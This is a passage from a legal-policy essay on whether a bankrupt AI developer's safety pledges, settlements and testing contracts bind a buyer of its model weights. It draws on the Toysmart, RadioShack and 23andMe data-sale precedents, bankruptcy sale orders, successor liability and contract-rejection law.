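Land also stays in one state, so Ohio could be sure that its law would apply to whoever bought the site. Section 959(b) relies on the same idea when it refers to the state "in which such property is situated" (FindLaw, *28 U.S.C. § 959*). Larkfield, by contrast, might keep copies of its weights in Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, and could move them in an afternoon. States usually regulate an online service because their residents use it, wherever its servers are. That works well against a buyer that sells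 access to the public, but much less well against a foreign buyer or one that uses the model only inside its own business.

Copying strengthens the states' position in one respect. A rule for everyone who runs the model applies to each holder separately, so if Larkfield sold copies to five companies, a state could regulate all five. But once a buyer has posted the weights online, nobody can reliably recall them, whereas waste can eventually be removed from a site. A law that punishes harm afterward would do little about such a release. To prevent it, the state would need a rule that applied before release and would have to learn of the buyer's plans in time.

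### What sale orders preserve

Sale orders commonly include a clause confirming regulators' power over the buyer. For example, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Order (A) Approving the Purchase Agreement* (2026) let the magnesium producer US Magnesium sell property to a Utah state agency. Nothing in the order blocks enforcement of "any police or regulatory liability to a governmental unit" that a company would have "as the post-sale owner or operator of property."

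The same order also permanently bars governments and other creditors from pursuing the buyer over claims tied to the company's business before the sale. Together, the two provisions separate the seller's past liabilities from the new owner's duties. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency claimed liens on the property. The buyer took the property free of those liens, which were transferred to no more than $2 million of the sale proceeds, but as the new owner it must still obey environmental law.

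The clause creates no duties, but it spares regulators an argument about how far the order's very broad bars extend, like the one that led to a trial over Chrysler's sale order. It also leaves other courts free to interpret the order in regulatory cases, so Utah would not need to return to the Delaware court each time it wanted to enforce its own law.

The 23andMe sale had a similar clause, which suggests that courts will use it for a company whose main asset is data. But the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors' Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025) added that the buyer would not take on liability for violations of state law before the closing. Under such a clause, an attorney general could not fine Larkfield's buyer for Larkfield's failure to report an incident, but could act if the buyer broke a reporting law that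 applied to it after the sale.

### Whether the buyer inherits the settlement

Larkfield's settlement with the state is harder to extend to a buyer, because it is an order against one company. Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them, if they have actual notice of it. Many states have similar rules for their own courts. A buyer that negotiates independently and has no part in a scheme to evade the order does not obviously fit any of these categories.

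The Supreme Court has still allowed some orders to reach buyers. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), it let the National Labor Relations Board address an order to a company's "successors and assigns." But the Court explained that those words bind only parties the law would reach without them. They matter most when a company transfers its business to evade an order.

The Supreme Court went further in *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), holding that the National Labor Relations Board could make the buyer of a soft-drink bottler's business rehire a driver whom the bottler had illegally fired, and share liability for his back pay. The buyer knew that the Board had ordered the bottler to rehire and compensate the driver, and it carried on the business without substantial change. The Court considered the buyer's liability fair because the buyer could have negotiated a lower price or an indemnity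 from the seller.

A company that bought Larkfield's model, kept its engineers and knew about the settlement would closely resemble the buyer in the bottling case. But that case relied heavily on federal labor policy, and the sale took place outside bankruptcy. Larkfield's buyer would cite the TWA case, where damages could satisfy the discrimination charges even if the EEOC wanted an injunction. The attorney general could answer that no payment replaces age checks for children who have not signed up yet. The attorney general has the better argument on the age checks, but the unpaid penalties are much closer to the claims in TWA.

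The wording of the sale order could decide the matter first. The 23andMe order transferred the assets free of "orders and decrees of any court" and declared that the buyer was not a successor. The US Magnesium order also rejected successor liability, but it preserved Utah's power to enforce environmental duties "arising from the Consent Decree," a settlement reached before the sale. Larkfield's attorney general would want a provision like Utah's. It may be harder to get from a private buyer than from US Magnesium's buyer, which was part of the state government.

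The attorney general would also have to object before the deadline. Both orders treat anyone who held an interest in the property and did not object as having consented to the sale, and consent is one of the five conditions for removing an interest. A state that missed the deadline could therefore lose its best argument.

If the settlement does not bind the buyer, the state can still sue the buyer under the consumer-protection law it used against Larkfield. But it would have to prove that the buyer broke that law, whereas under the settlement it would only have to show that the buyer disobeyed the order. The state would probably lose the yearly audit, because Larkfield agreed to it in the settlement and ordinary consumer law is unlikely to require one.

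### What this does for a voluntary pledge

Supporters of the clean-title view can reply that public law binds the buyer only to what it already requires. If no law requires the safeguards in Larkfield's pledge, the attorney general has nothing to enforce when the buyer drops them, even if the sale order preserves all of the state's regulatory powers.

The reply is largely right, although a pledge can have some indirect legal effect. Legislators can require companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which would turn a pledge into a legal duty for any company the statute covers. A pledge might also serve as evidence in a negligence case. Suppose Larkfield's framework says the model needs a filter to block questions about making pathogens, and the buyer reads the test results, removes the filter anyway, and someone is hurt. A court could consider that the model's developers thought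 the filter was necessary. But that would help only after the harm, and only because the law already required the buyer to take reasonable care.

The Character.AI case suggests that the states do not expect existing law to be enough. Oregon objected that a buyer would have no obligation to honor users' requests to delete their data (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). This is probably overstated, because Oregon and several other states already give consumers a right to deletion. But the states asked the judge to keep certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, out of the sale (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026), rather than wait and regulate the buyer later.

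## The view that a sale can be made conditional on keeping the promises

States have good reason to make such requests before a sale closes. Until then, the debtor needs a judge's approval and the buyer wants to finish quickly, so both may accept terms that no law would otherwise impose. On the conditional-sale view, those terms can include a promise by the buyer to keep the seller's commitments. The debtor could write that promise into the sale agreement, a regulator could demand it in return for dropping an objection, or the judge could refuse to approve a sale without it. Because the buyer would have made the promise itself, nobody would need to prove that the commitments attached to Larkfield's weights or that the buyer was Larkfield's successor.

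The evidence for this view comes from sales of customer data. Several failed companies had promised never to sell their customers' information, then tried to sell it to pay their creditors. The resulting disputes are the best record of how a promise on a website can bind a buyer and what that costs creditors, though the rules for those sales may not fit safety pledges.

### Toysmart's qualified buyer

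Starting in September 1999, the online toy retailer Toysmart.com promised in its privacy policy that information from people who registered would "never be shared with a third party." The company shut down in May 2000 and invited bids for its assets, including its customer list. It was willing to sell the list separately and to more than one buyer. The list covered about 250,000 customers and included family profiles with children's names and birthdates. Creditors forced Toysmart into bankruptcy in June.

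TRUSTe, a nonprofit whose privacy seal Toysmart displayed, alerted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. On July 10, the FTC announced that all five commissioners had voted to sue. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that Toysmart's promise never to sell customers' information became deceptive when the company offered that information for sale. This argument did not depend on whether the privacy policy was a contract or whether any customer had lost money. The FTC asked a federal court to stop the sale and to declare that a transfer to any third party would break the law.

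Eleven days later, the FTC settled for less. Toysmart could sell the list, but only with the whole website and only to a "qualified buyer," meaning a company in a related market that expressly agreed to become Toysmart's successor for the customer information. Under ordinary successor liability rules, that agreement would bind the buyer. The buyer would have to follow Toysmart's privacy policy and could use the existing data in new ways only after telling customers and getting their consent. If the bankruptcy court did not approve such a sale or a reorganization plan within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the list.

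Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Swindle, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, wrote that "'never' really means never," but would have accepted the same sale if customers had consented to it. Anthony, in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony*, argued that a buyer's similarity to Toysmart was no substitute for giving customers notice and a choice. Thompson, in *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson*, voted for the settlement because Toysmart had built the list by making the promise. He reasoned that the promise was therefore "the very basis for the existence of the asset," and that a buyer that took on Toysmart's obligations would be keeping it.

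Thompson came close to saying that the promise attached to the property. But that argument works only if a successor is not a third party, and Thomas Reilly, the attorney general of Massachusetts, thought a successor plainly was one. Reilly also argued that the policy was a contract with consumers, according to Computerworld's *Attorneys general seek block Toysmart data sale*. In August 2000, Judge Carol Kenner denied Toysmart's motion to approve the settlement, as LinuxSecurity reported in *Toysmart, FTC overruled on sale of customer data*. She saw no need to decide the matter until a buyer acceptable to the creditors came forward. No qualified buyer ever bought the list, so the condition that regulators later treated as a model never governed a sale of Toysmart's data.

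The dispute ended in January 2001 with a payment to destroy the list. A Walt Disney subsidiary that owned 60 percent of Toysmart offered the creditors $50,000, and the FTC and 44 state attorneys general agreed to the deal, according to ClickZ's *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*. Another company had offered more than $100,000 for the data. The creditors took the lower offer because the list was losing value as it aged and the FTC had promised to revive its lawsuit, with more than 40 attorneys general ready to join it. Kenner approved the deal but required Toysmart's lawyers to keep the list until creditors' claims were satisfied and then destroy it, instead of handing it to Disney's subsidiary (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, *FTC vs. Toysmart*, 2001).

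Creditors in this case accepted less money for an outcome that honored a promise, but they gave up very little. They claimed about $25 million, so a $100,000 sale would have paid them 0.4 cents on the dollar, while the settlement paid 0.2 cents. Larkfield's suppliers would lose 15 cents on the dollar by accepting the safer bid, so they would have far more reason to risk a long lawsuit.

Disney's subsidiary also paid for something it could never use. A foundation or government that wanted Larkfield's safety commitments to survive could do the same by offering the creditors the missing $60 million.

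### The test Congress wrote in 2005

Congress added rules for such sales to the Bankruptcy Code in 2005. Section 363(b)(1) sets the conditions for a sale, and section 332 creates the consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court. Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri examined the rules closely in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which approved the sale of 23andMe.

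The rules apply only if the debtor, when offering a product or service, told individuals that it would not transfer their personally identifiable information to unaffiliated companies, and that policy was in effect on the day the bankruptcy began. This information includes names, addresses, phone numbers and card numbers that people gave the company to get a product or service for personal or household use.

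Walsh held that only the formal privacy policy in force on the day of the filing counts, not reassurances elsewhere on the company's website. A debtor could therefore loosen its policy just before it files. In a 2023 article, Judge Christopher Bradley called this "an invitation for mischief." Walsh agreed, but expected the harm to be limited because other laws still apply and the court can call for an ombudsman anyway.

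A debtor subject to the test can still sell if the sale is consistent with its policy. For example, a policy might ban sales to outsiders but allow a sale of the whole business. If the sale conflicts with the policy, the judge must order the U.S. Trustee to appoint an ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing.

Under section 332, the ombudsman's advice may cover the debtor's privacy policy, the privacy that consumers would lose or gain, other costs and benefits to them, and alternatives that would reduce the harm. In the 23andMe case, the ombudsman also had to consider whether the sale would violate laws outside bankruptcy. An ombudsman can speak at the hearing but cannot veto the sale.

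The judge can then approve a sale that conflicts with the policy, after giving "due consideration" to the sale's facts, circumstances and conditions and finding that "no showing was made" that it would violate other law. This wording favors the seller because the judge can approve the sale without finding it lawful, as long as nobody has shown that it is unlawful. An objector therefore has to do more than raise doubts.

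The test does not require the buyer to keep the debtor's promises. Walsh concluded that Congress wanted to let debtors address, and "possibly to contravene," privacy policies that got in the way of a sale. The test therefore gives a failing company a lawful way to break a privacy promise. Objectors get a hearing, an official report and a judge who must consider conditions, which puts them in a better position to bargain.

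### RadioShack's 117 million files

The electronics chain RadioShack filed for bankruptcy in February 2015 with records on 117 million customers. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *RadioShack's Consumer Data*, put this at 37 percent of the U.S. population, although RadioShack warned that many entries might be duplicates or out of date. Since at least 2004, RadioShack had told customers on its website that it would not sell or rent their information to "anyone at any time." It had also posted signs in its stores saying that it did not sell its mailing list. A sale would conflict with these policies, and Elise Frejka became the ombudsman.

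Texas objected on March 25, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office. The state argued that selling customer data would break RadioShack's promises and therefore violate state consumer-protection laws, and 37 other states raised similar concerns. RadioShack was then selling about 1,750 stores to General Wireless, a subsidiary of its largest shareholder. Frejka told the judge that this sale did not include personal data, according to Reuters's *Shoppers' personal info not part of RadioShack sale* (2015). RadioShack had withdrawn the data but included it in a second auction in May, according to CIO's *RadioShack, US states reach agreement on sale of customer data*. General Wireless also won that auction.

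Apple argued that RadioShack could not sell information about Apple's customers because it was not property of the estate. RadioShack had disclaimed any interest in that information in its contract to resell Apple products, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC, State Regulators and Apple Weigh In* (2015). A court that accepted this argument would not need to set conditions for selling the information, because the debtor would have no right to sell it.

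The states, RadioShack and General Wireless began mediation on May 14. Two days later Jessica Rich (2015), the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Frejka. She warned that a sale could be a deceptive or unfair practice, but acknowledged that a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors. She said the FTC's concerns would greatly diminish under four conditions, which she took from the Toysmart settlement:

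- RadioShack does not sell the customer information on its own.
- The buyer is in substantially the same lines of business.
- The buyer agrees to follow RadioShack's privacy policies for this information.
- The buyer gets customers' affirmative consent before making any material change to those policies that affects the information.

RadioShack could instead ask its customers for consent to the transfer and delete the data of anyone who did not give it. Rich reasoned that a buyer who met the four conditions would essentially be a new owner of the same business, whereas the highest bidder in an open auction might have no reputation to protect. In her letter, she called the Toysmart settlement a "precedent," although the bankruptcy court had declined to approve it.

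Judge Brendan Shannon approved a mediated agreement on May 20, less than a week after the talks began, according to the Georgia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Olens Joins with State Attorneys General on Agreement* (2015). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Healey Announces Settlement with RadioShack Over the Sale of Customer Data* (2015) and SC Magazine's *RadioShack, state coalition reach terms on sale of customer data* give its main limits:

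| Type of data | RadioShack's records | What General Wireless could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Customer files | 117 million | At most 67 million |
| Categories of purchase data | 21 | 7 |
| Email addresses | 8.5 million | Addresses from the previous two years, if the customer had asked for product information and did not opt out |

RadioShack agreed to destroy the remaining files and to withhold phone numbers, birth dates, card numbers and Social Security numbers. General Wireless agreed to follow RadioShack's existing privacy policy and not to sell or share the data, even with its business partner Sprint. The Texas Attorney General's Office announced that the "overwhelming bulk" of the data would be destroyed, even though 57 percent of the customer files could be transferred. Those 67 million files would include only seven of the 21 categories of purchase data, which would be 19 percent of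 the total if every file contained all 21 categories.

The agreement went beyond Rich's four conditions, which did not require RadioShack to destroy anything, but it did not adopt her alternative of affirmative consent. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *RadioShack Agrees to Significant Limitations in Sale of Customer Data* (2015), thought the agreement might become the "de facto standard" for selling customer information in bankruptcy. The parties could compromise partly because they could divide the customer list, which is much easier to divide than the weights of a single model.

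### 23andMe's sale to its founder

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Hackers had accessed the data of about 7 million customers in 2023, and the resulting legal claims had strained its finances. By June, 1.9 million customers had deleted their accounts after the filing, leaving about 13 million.

23andMe's privacy statement was much looser than RadioShack's. Since 2007, every version had warned customers that the company might sell their information as part of a sale of its assets, and had said that the statement would then apply to the buyer. The company therefore asked Walsh to rule that it did not need an ombudsman. He declined, and the company later agreed to one. The U.S. Trustee chose Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis.

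Seven bidders took part in an auction in May. The drug company Regeneron won with $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created and funded, came second with $146 million, but then raised its offer to $305 million. Walsh allowed a final round, Regeneron did not bid again, and 23andMe chose TTAM on June 13.

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia had objected to a sale, largely over privacy. In the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Objection to Sale* (2025), a group of them described 23andMe as specializing in "collection and monetization of human genetic data." Several states require a genetic-testing company to get a customer's separate, express consent before it transfers genetic data to someone else. 23andMe had not asked for that consent. On June 14 it switched to a structure that might avoid the need for consent,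 in which it would move the business into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM.

Most of the objecting states stopped opposing the sale. According to the sale order from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, one group consented partly because Wojcicki, the largest shareholder and former chief executive, would fund the purchase and run the business, and partly because the data would not move. Justin Leonard, a lawyer for Oregon, stressed that the privacy policies, security and management would stay the same, OPB reported in *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). Some states kept the right to object if the business went to Regeneron instead, so their consent in effect depended on who the buyer was. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still opposed the sale.

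### State limits on transfer still applied

23andMe and TTAM argued that bankruptcy law overrode the five states' consent requirements. Section 363(b)(1) mentions compliance with other law only in its rule for sales that conflict with the debtor's privacy policy, so they reasoned that a company whose policy allowed a sale could ignore state limits on transferring personal data. Judge Walsh knew of no earlier decision on the question.

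He rejected the argument, relying first on older cases about property with limits on who could acquire it. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Board of Trade v. Johnson* (1924) concerned a bankrupt trader's seat on a commodities exchange. Lawyers generally read it to mean that the trustee could not sell the seat without following the exchange's rules. *In re Schauer* (1987) concerned certificates that a farm cooperative had issued to the debtors. The trustee wanted to sell them without the consent of the cooperative's board, which the bylaws required. The Eighth Circuit, whose decisions bind courts in Missouri, held that the Code did not expressly authorize a sale that violated state and contract law. The underlying principle is that the estate has no greater rights than the debtor had.

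The wording and history of the 2005 rules supported the same conclusion. Walsh read section 363(b)(1) as an extra limit on the power to sell, so a debtor that satisfies it must still obey other laws. A House committee had written in its report that the new provision "does not preempt applicable nonbankruptcy law." On the companies' theory, a debtor with a loose enough privacy policy could sell its customers' data to a convicted identity thief even if state law forbade it. Walsh also cited laws on selling firearms, bald eagles and human organs, and saw no sign that Congress meant to exempt a bankruptcy trustee from them.

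This reasoning also helps the public-law view, because it lets a state regulate the sale itself as well as the buyer's later conduct. If a law allowed only licensed companies to acquire the weights of dangerous models, Larkfield would probably have to find a licensed buyer. But Walsh left room for exceptions, such as a state law that directly frustrates a clear purpose of Congress. A Delaware court also would not have to follow his decision.

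The states still lost, because their laws did not cover this deal. Walsh agreed that moving the data to the new subsidiary was a transfer, but held that a wholly owned subsidiary was not a "third party" or a separate "person" under the statutes. Otherwise, he reasoned, a testing company might need every customer's consent to reorganize its business. Selling the subsidiary to TTAM required no consent either, because none of the laws regulated who could own a testing company. A legislature that wanted to control who gets a dangerous model would therefore have to regulate sales of the company that holds the weights as well as sales of the weights.

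Texas also relied on a statute that gives people a property right in their DNA samples and test results. 23andMe replied that it was selling only its own interests, so customers would have the same rights after the sale. Walsh read the Texas statute as letting customers opt out or demand deletion, and held that it did not require the company to ask them first. Because 23andMe was not trying to remove customers' property rights, he did not have to decide whether a court could do so under section 363(f).

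### Why the judge approved the sale

Walsh found that 23andMe's privacy policies either authorized the sale or did not prohibit it. He still weighed the facts and conditions, because he could hardly imagine approving a disputed sale without doing so. The price was nearly six times the opening bid of $52 million, and it would go mainly to the company's primary creditors, who were customers and former customers affected by the data breach. Many of the people the privacy promises protected would therefore receive money from the sale. At Larkfield, the money would go to suppliers, while the public bore the risk from the model.

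TTAM had also agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy and offer jobs to all of its employees. It accepted further obligations in the purchase agreement:

- It would let customers delete their data and opt out of research in perpetuity.
- It would obey applicable privacy laws even if it could claim an exemption as a nonprofit.
- It would not share personal information with insurance companies.
- It would accept limits on its own future mergers, asset sales and bankruptcy transactions.
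- It would give customers two years of identity-theft monitoring.

TTAM also planned to set up an independent privacy advisory board within 90 days. Walsh acknowledged that there was disagreement about how effective some of these measures would be, and that some states' laws might already require parts of them. He also recognized that TTAM could change direction or suffer a breach of its own. He wrote that a court could do nothing to guarantee the data's safety after the sale closed, although TTAM would still be subject to legislation, regulation and lawsuits.

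The most effective argument for approval was that the states could not stop TTAM from getting the business. If the sale failed, 23andMe could propose a Chapter 11 plan that made TTAM the owner of the existing company. No assets would move, so the consent laws would not apply, and TTAM's additional privacy undertakings would not apply either. 23andMe estimated that a plan would cost at least $20 million, which Walsh found plausible despite the lack of direct evidence. Blocking the sale would most likely have led to the same owner, weaker privacy protections and less money for creditors.

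Such a plan could help a regulator in Larkfield's case. Larkfield would keep its weights under new owners, so its settlement with the state would still name the company that ran the model. The voluntary pledge would be no safer, because the new owners could rewrite it as easily as the old managers could.

### The ombudsman's rejected proposals

Richards, the ombudsman, could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policies, or rule out that it would break the law. He thought it highly unlikely that a typical customer had understood what the privacy statement allowed in a bankruptcy. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *23andMe Bankruptcy*, called his report "a conclusion searching for supporting facts." It complained that he had not addressed whether a buyer that took over 23andMe's promises would be acting consistently with them, as Thompson had essentially argued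 about Toysmart.

Richards wanted TTAM to get each customer's express consent before receiving the data, or at least before using it. Walsh agreed that this would protect customers well, but refused to require it. He reasoned that the sale would change little for customers, and that TTAM might not close at the agreed price if it needed their consent. Wojcicki had testified that California and Texas alone accounted for about three years of the company's growth. If TTAM did not close, 23andMe would probably turn to a chapter 11 plan, which required no consent.

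Walsh also declined to require special procedures for deceased customers' data, such as letting their next of kin delete it. He had little evidence about the company's current practice and did not want to alter the deal without more.

The proposal most like a safety pledge was a duty not to use customers' data against their best interests. Walsh thought it would protect people strongly but saw no practical way to impose it. He asked who would decide what the duty required, who could sue to enforce it and which tribunal would settle disputes. He suggested that Richards take the idea to legislators. A vague promise to develop AI responsibly would raise the same questions, but a promise to give a named evaluator access 30 days before each release would be much easier to write into a sale.

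Walsh only assumed he had the authority to impose conditions like these. In a footnote, though, he wrote that a debtor's refusal to consider privacy could at some point show a lack of sound business judgment. He was also confident that a bankruptcy court could prevent a miscarriage of justice. A judge who wanted to stop a reckless sale of dangerous weights could cite that footnote, but it is weak support for detailed safety conditions.

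California tried to pause the sale while it appealed. Walsh's court refused on July 7, and District Judge Matthew Schelp refused on July 10. Schelp doubted that California had standing, because it had not shown that the sale harmed the state, and he found no likely violation of its genetic-privacy law, as Bloomberg Law reported in *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* (2025). The Eighth Circuit also denied a pause, and TTAM completed the purchase, according to White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update*. California dropped its appeal in August, as Bloomberg Law reported in *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025). As a result, no appeals court decided whether Walsh was right about state limits on transfer or about the subsidiary.

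California kept pursuing the old company, now called Chrome Holding, over the 2023 breach. In July 2026, Walsh ruled that the company's Chapter 11 plan barred the state's claims for money but not for other remedies, according to Stempel's *California cannot seek damages from 23andMe successor over 2023 data breach* (2026). The two sides settled for $6 million in October, subject to court approval, and customers kept the right to ask for deletion, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026).

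### How much the statute contributed

No judge in these three cases forced a privacy condition on an unwilling buyer. The FTC negotiated the qualified-buyer terms with Toysmart, the parties in RadioShack agreed to limits on its data in mediation, and TTAM agreed to its undertakings before Walsh ruled. The judge rejected an ombudsman's request for further conditions.

The sale of Invitae, another genetic-testing company, suggests that the statute may offer little protection when nobody objects. Walsh believed it was the only earlier case in which a debtor had sold genetic data under section 363. When a New Jersey court handled the case in 2024, no party objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman. Invitae's buyer may have made its own privacy promises, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a judge is unlikely to examine a promise closely if nobody raises it.

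Pressure worked best when it had legal backing. Toysmart's creditors accepted $50,000 because they expected to spend years in court if they took more. RadioShack's policy triggered the 2005 test, so the states could raise their concerns with an ombudsman and a judge who had to consider them. The sale also arguably violated the states' consumer-protection laws. A public campaign to save Larkfield's safety pledge would have much less effect on the buyer if no regulator could credibly threaten to sue or delay the sale.

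Delay does not always help the objectors. It frightened Toysmart's creditors because they had no other way to sell the list without a dispute. At 23andMe, the cost of delay became a reason to approve the sale, because the company had an alternative to which the states' objections would not have applied. Before demanding safety terms, Larkfield's attorney general would need to know whether the lender or the managers had a similar alternative.

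These precedents offer even less guidance on price. TTAM offered $49 million more than Regeneron, so 23andMe did not have to choose between its privacy undertakings and its creditors. Toysmart's creditors gave up only a little more than $50,000. None of the three cases is therefore a precedent for a judge to accept $60 million less because one of Larkfield's bidders promises to be safer.

Legislators could replace some of this bargaining with a rule. In May 2025, three U.S. senators introduced the Don't Sell My DNA Act, which would require written notice and affirmative consent before a company could sell genetic data in bankruptcy. A buyer that knew of such a requirement before the auction would include the cost in its bid, and objectors would not have to win the same protection in each case.

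A negotiated condition also needs someone who can enforce it after the sale. TTAM made its promises in a purchase agreement with a company that was selling nearly everything it owned, although some states had separate arrangements with the two sides. RadioShack's buyer signed an agreement directly with state attorneys general, 17 by Alston & Bird's count. If Larkfield's buyer promised only Larkfield that it would keep testing the model, the promise might be hard to enforce once Larkfield had paid its creditors and closed. The attorney general should therefore ask to sign the agreement too.

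## Whether a safety pledge is a contract, and what rejection does to it

The clean-title view assumes that nobody could have enforced Larkfield's public safety pledge even before the company failed. If the pledge was a contract, that assumption is wrong, and the buyer's lawyers have a counterparty to deal with before the sale closes. State contract law determines whether it was one, and bankruptcy law then determines what the contract is worth, often only cents on the dollar.

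### Whether anyone accepted the pledge

In the United States, a contract generally requires an offer, acceptance and consideration, which means each side gives something in exchange for what it gets. It also requires an identifiable counterparty to accept the offer.

A company can make an offer to the whole world. In the English case *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Co.* (1893), a company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. A woman used it, caught influenza and won the £100 in court, because she had accepted the offer by meeting its conditions. Larkfield's pledge only describes how Larkfield will behave and includes no request for anyone else to act, so a member of the public has nothing to accept and gives nothing in return.

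Some real pledges are worded more like contracts. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 organizations that "have agreed to" the commitments and "undertake" to develop their most advanced models responsibly. But the text calls the commitments voluntary, and even if the two governments were the counterparties, as one could argue, it is hard to identify anything they gave in exchange.

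Developers also keep the power to change their pledges. Courts call a promise illusory if the person who made it remains free to drop it, and an illusory promise cannot support a contract. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. Earlier that year the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an insider's personal views, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

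The problem is not specific to Anthropic. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, found that leading developers revise their commitments unilaterally and that no forum exists where they must justify their safety decisions.

A paying customer has a better argument than a member of the public. Suppose a hospital chose Larkfield's model because of the pledge and spent $3 million connecting it to its records system. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise without consideration if the company should have expected people to rely on it and someone reasonably did. The hospital would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a document that Larkfield could rewrite at any time. Even if the hospital won, the buyer of the business wouldn't have to keep the safeguards. The hospital would probably get a $3 million claim instead,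 and would collect about $1.3 million on it if the business sold for $500 million.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have clarified how far a developer's early promises bind it. Musk helped to found OpenAI, so he was a much more plausible counterparty than a member of the public. His claims included breach of a founding contract, according to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026). But in May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and it never ruled on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

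Larkfield's public pledge is therefore almost certainly not a contract, but its signed testing agreement plainly is. The state can now enforce its settlement as a court order without relying on contract law, and Larkfield's statutory duty is not a contract.

Larkfield could bring its framework closer to a contract by hiring a reviewer to check its compliance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes voluntary reviews in which an independent party assesses whether a developer follows its own framework. The reviewer would clearly be the counterparty to a contract for such a review. But unless the contract said otherwise, it would only oblige Larkfield to give the reviewer access, and Larkfield could still weaken the framework before the review began.

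### What a debtor can do with a contract

Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a debtor decide which of its executory contracts to keep, but it does not define "executory." In the legislative history printed with *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 365*, a Senate committee wrote that the term generally covers contracts on which "performance remains due to some extent on both sides." Many courts use a stricter test that the law professor Vern Countryman developed in the 1970s. Troutman Pepper's *What Is Contract Rejection, When Does It Happen* describes a similar test, in which both sides have material ongoing obligations and either would breach by not performing.

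A loan usually fails both tests, because once the lender has handed over the money, only the borrower still has an obligation. Larkfield's testing agreement should pass both, because Larkfield still has to provide access to its next model and the evaluator still has to test it and report. If the evaluator had already delivered its last report, only Larkfield's unpaid bill would remain.

Harder cases have caused much confusion. *A New Approach to Executory Contracts*, a law review article, repeats complaints that the case law is "hopelessly convoluted." Some judges now skip the question of whether a contract is executory and go straight to the consequences of rejecting it. They follow the scholars Michael Andrew and Jay Westbrook, who argued that rejection is just a decision not to perform, which any party to a contract can make if it accepts the consequences.

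Larkfield can assume the testing agreement, which means keeping it, assume it and assign it to the buyer, or reject it. If Larkfield has already breached the agreement, perhaps by releasing a model without a test, then before assuming it Larkfield must cure the breach, compensate the evaluator for any loss and give adequate assurance that it will perform in future. Assignment also requires adequate assurance that the buyer will perform. After the assignment, the estate is not liable for the buyer's breaches.

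The judge has to approve the debtor's choice to reject a contract but normally defers to the debtor's business judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019) describes rejection as available "for any plausible economic reason," and saving the cost of a safety test is such a reason. The judge would not normally consider the effect on people outside the contract.

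In Chapter 11, Larkfield can put off deciding whether to assume or reject the testing agreement until the court confirms a plan, although the evaluator can ask the judge to set an earlier deadline. In Chapter 7, the law treats an executory contract as rejected if the trustee does not assume it within 60 days, unless the judge allows more time. A trustee could therefore reject the testing agreement without knowing it existed.

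A debtor that assumes a contract must accept its burdens along with its benefits, so a safety pledge could gain force from being included in a commercial contract. Suppose Larkfield's contracts with hospitals required it to follow its safety framework. A buyer that wanted the hospitals' fees would have to take over those contracts, including that requirement. The contracts would need to specify a fixed version of the framework, since otherwise the buyer could rewrite it. A buyer that wanted the weights only for its own research could decline to take the hospital contracts, and Larkfield would then reject them.

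### Why rejection does not cancel a contract

Until 2019, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a debtor could use rejection to take back rights it had already granted. In 2012 Tempnology, which made exercise clothing under the brand name Coolcore, gave Mission Product Holdings an exclusive license to distribute some of its products in the United States and a nonexclusive license to use its trademarks worldwide. The agreement was due to expire in July 2016. Tempnology filed for Chapter 11 in September 2015 and rejected the agreement.

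Both sides agreed that Tempnology could stop performing and that Mission could claim damages. Tempnology argued that Mission had also lost the right to use the trademarks. The bankruptcy court agreed, an appellate panel reversed, and the First Circuit sided with the bankruptcy court. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Mission. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented because he doubted that a live dispute remained after the license had expired.

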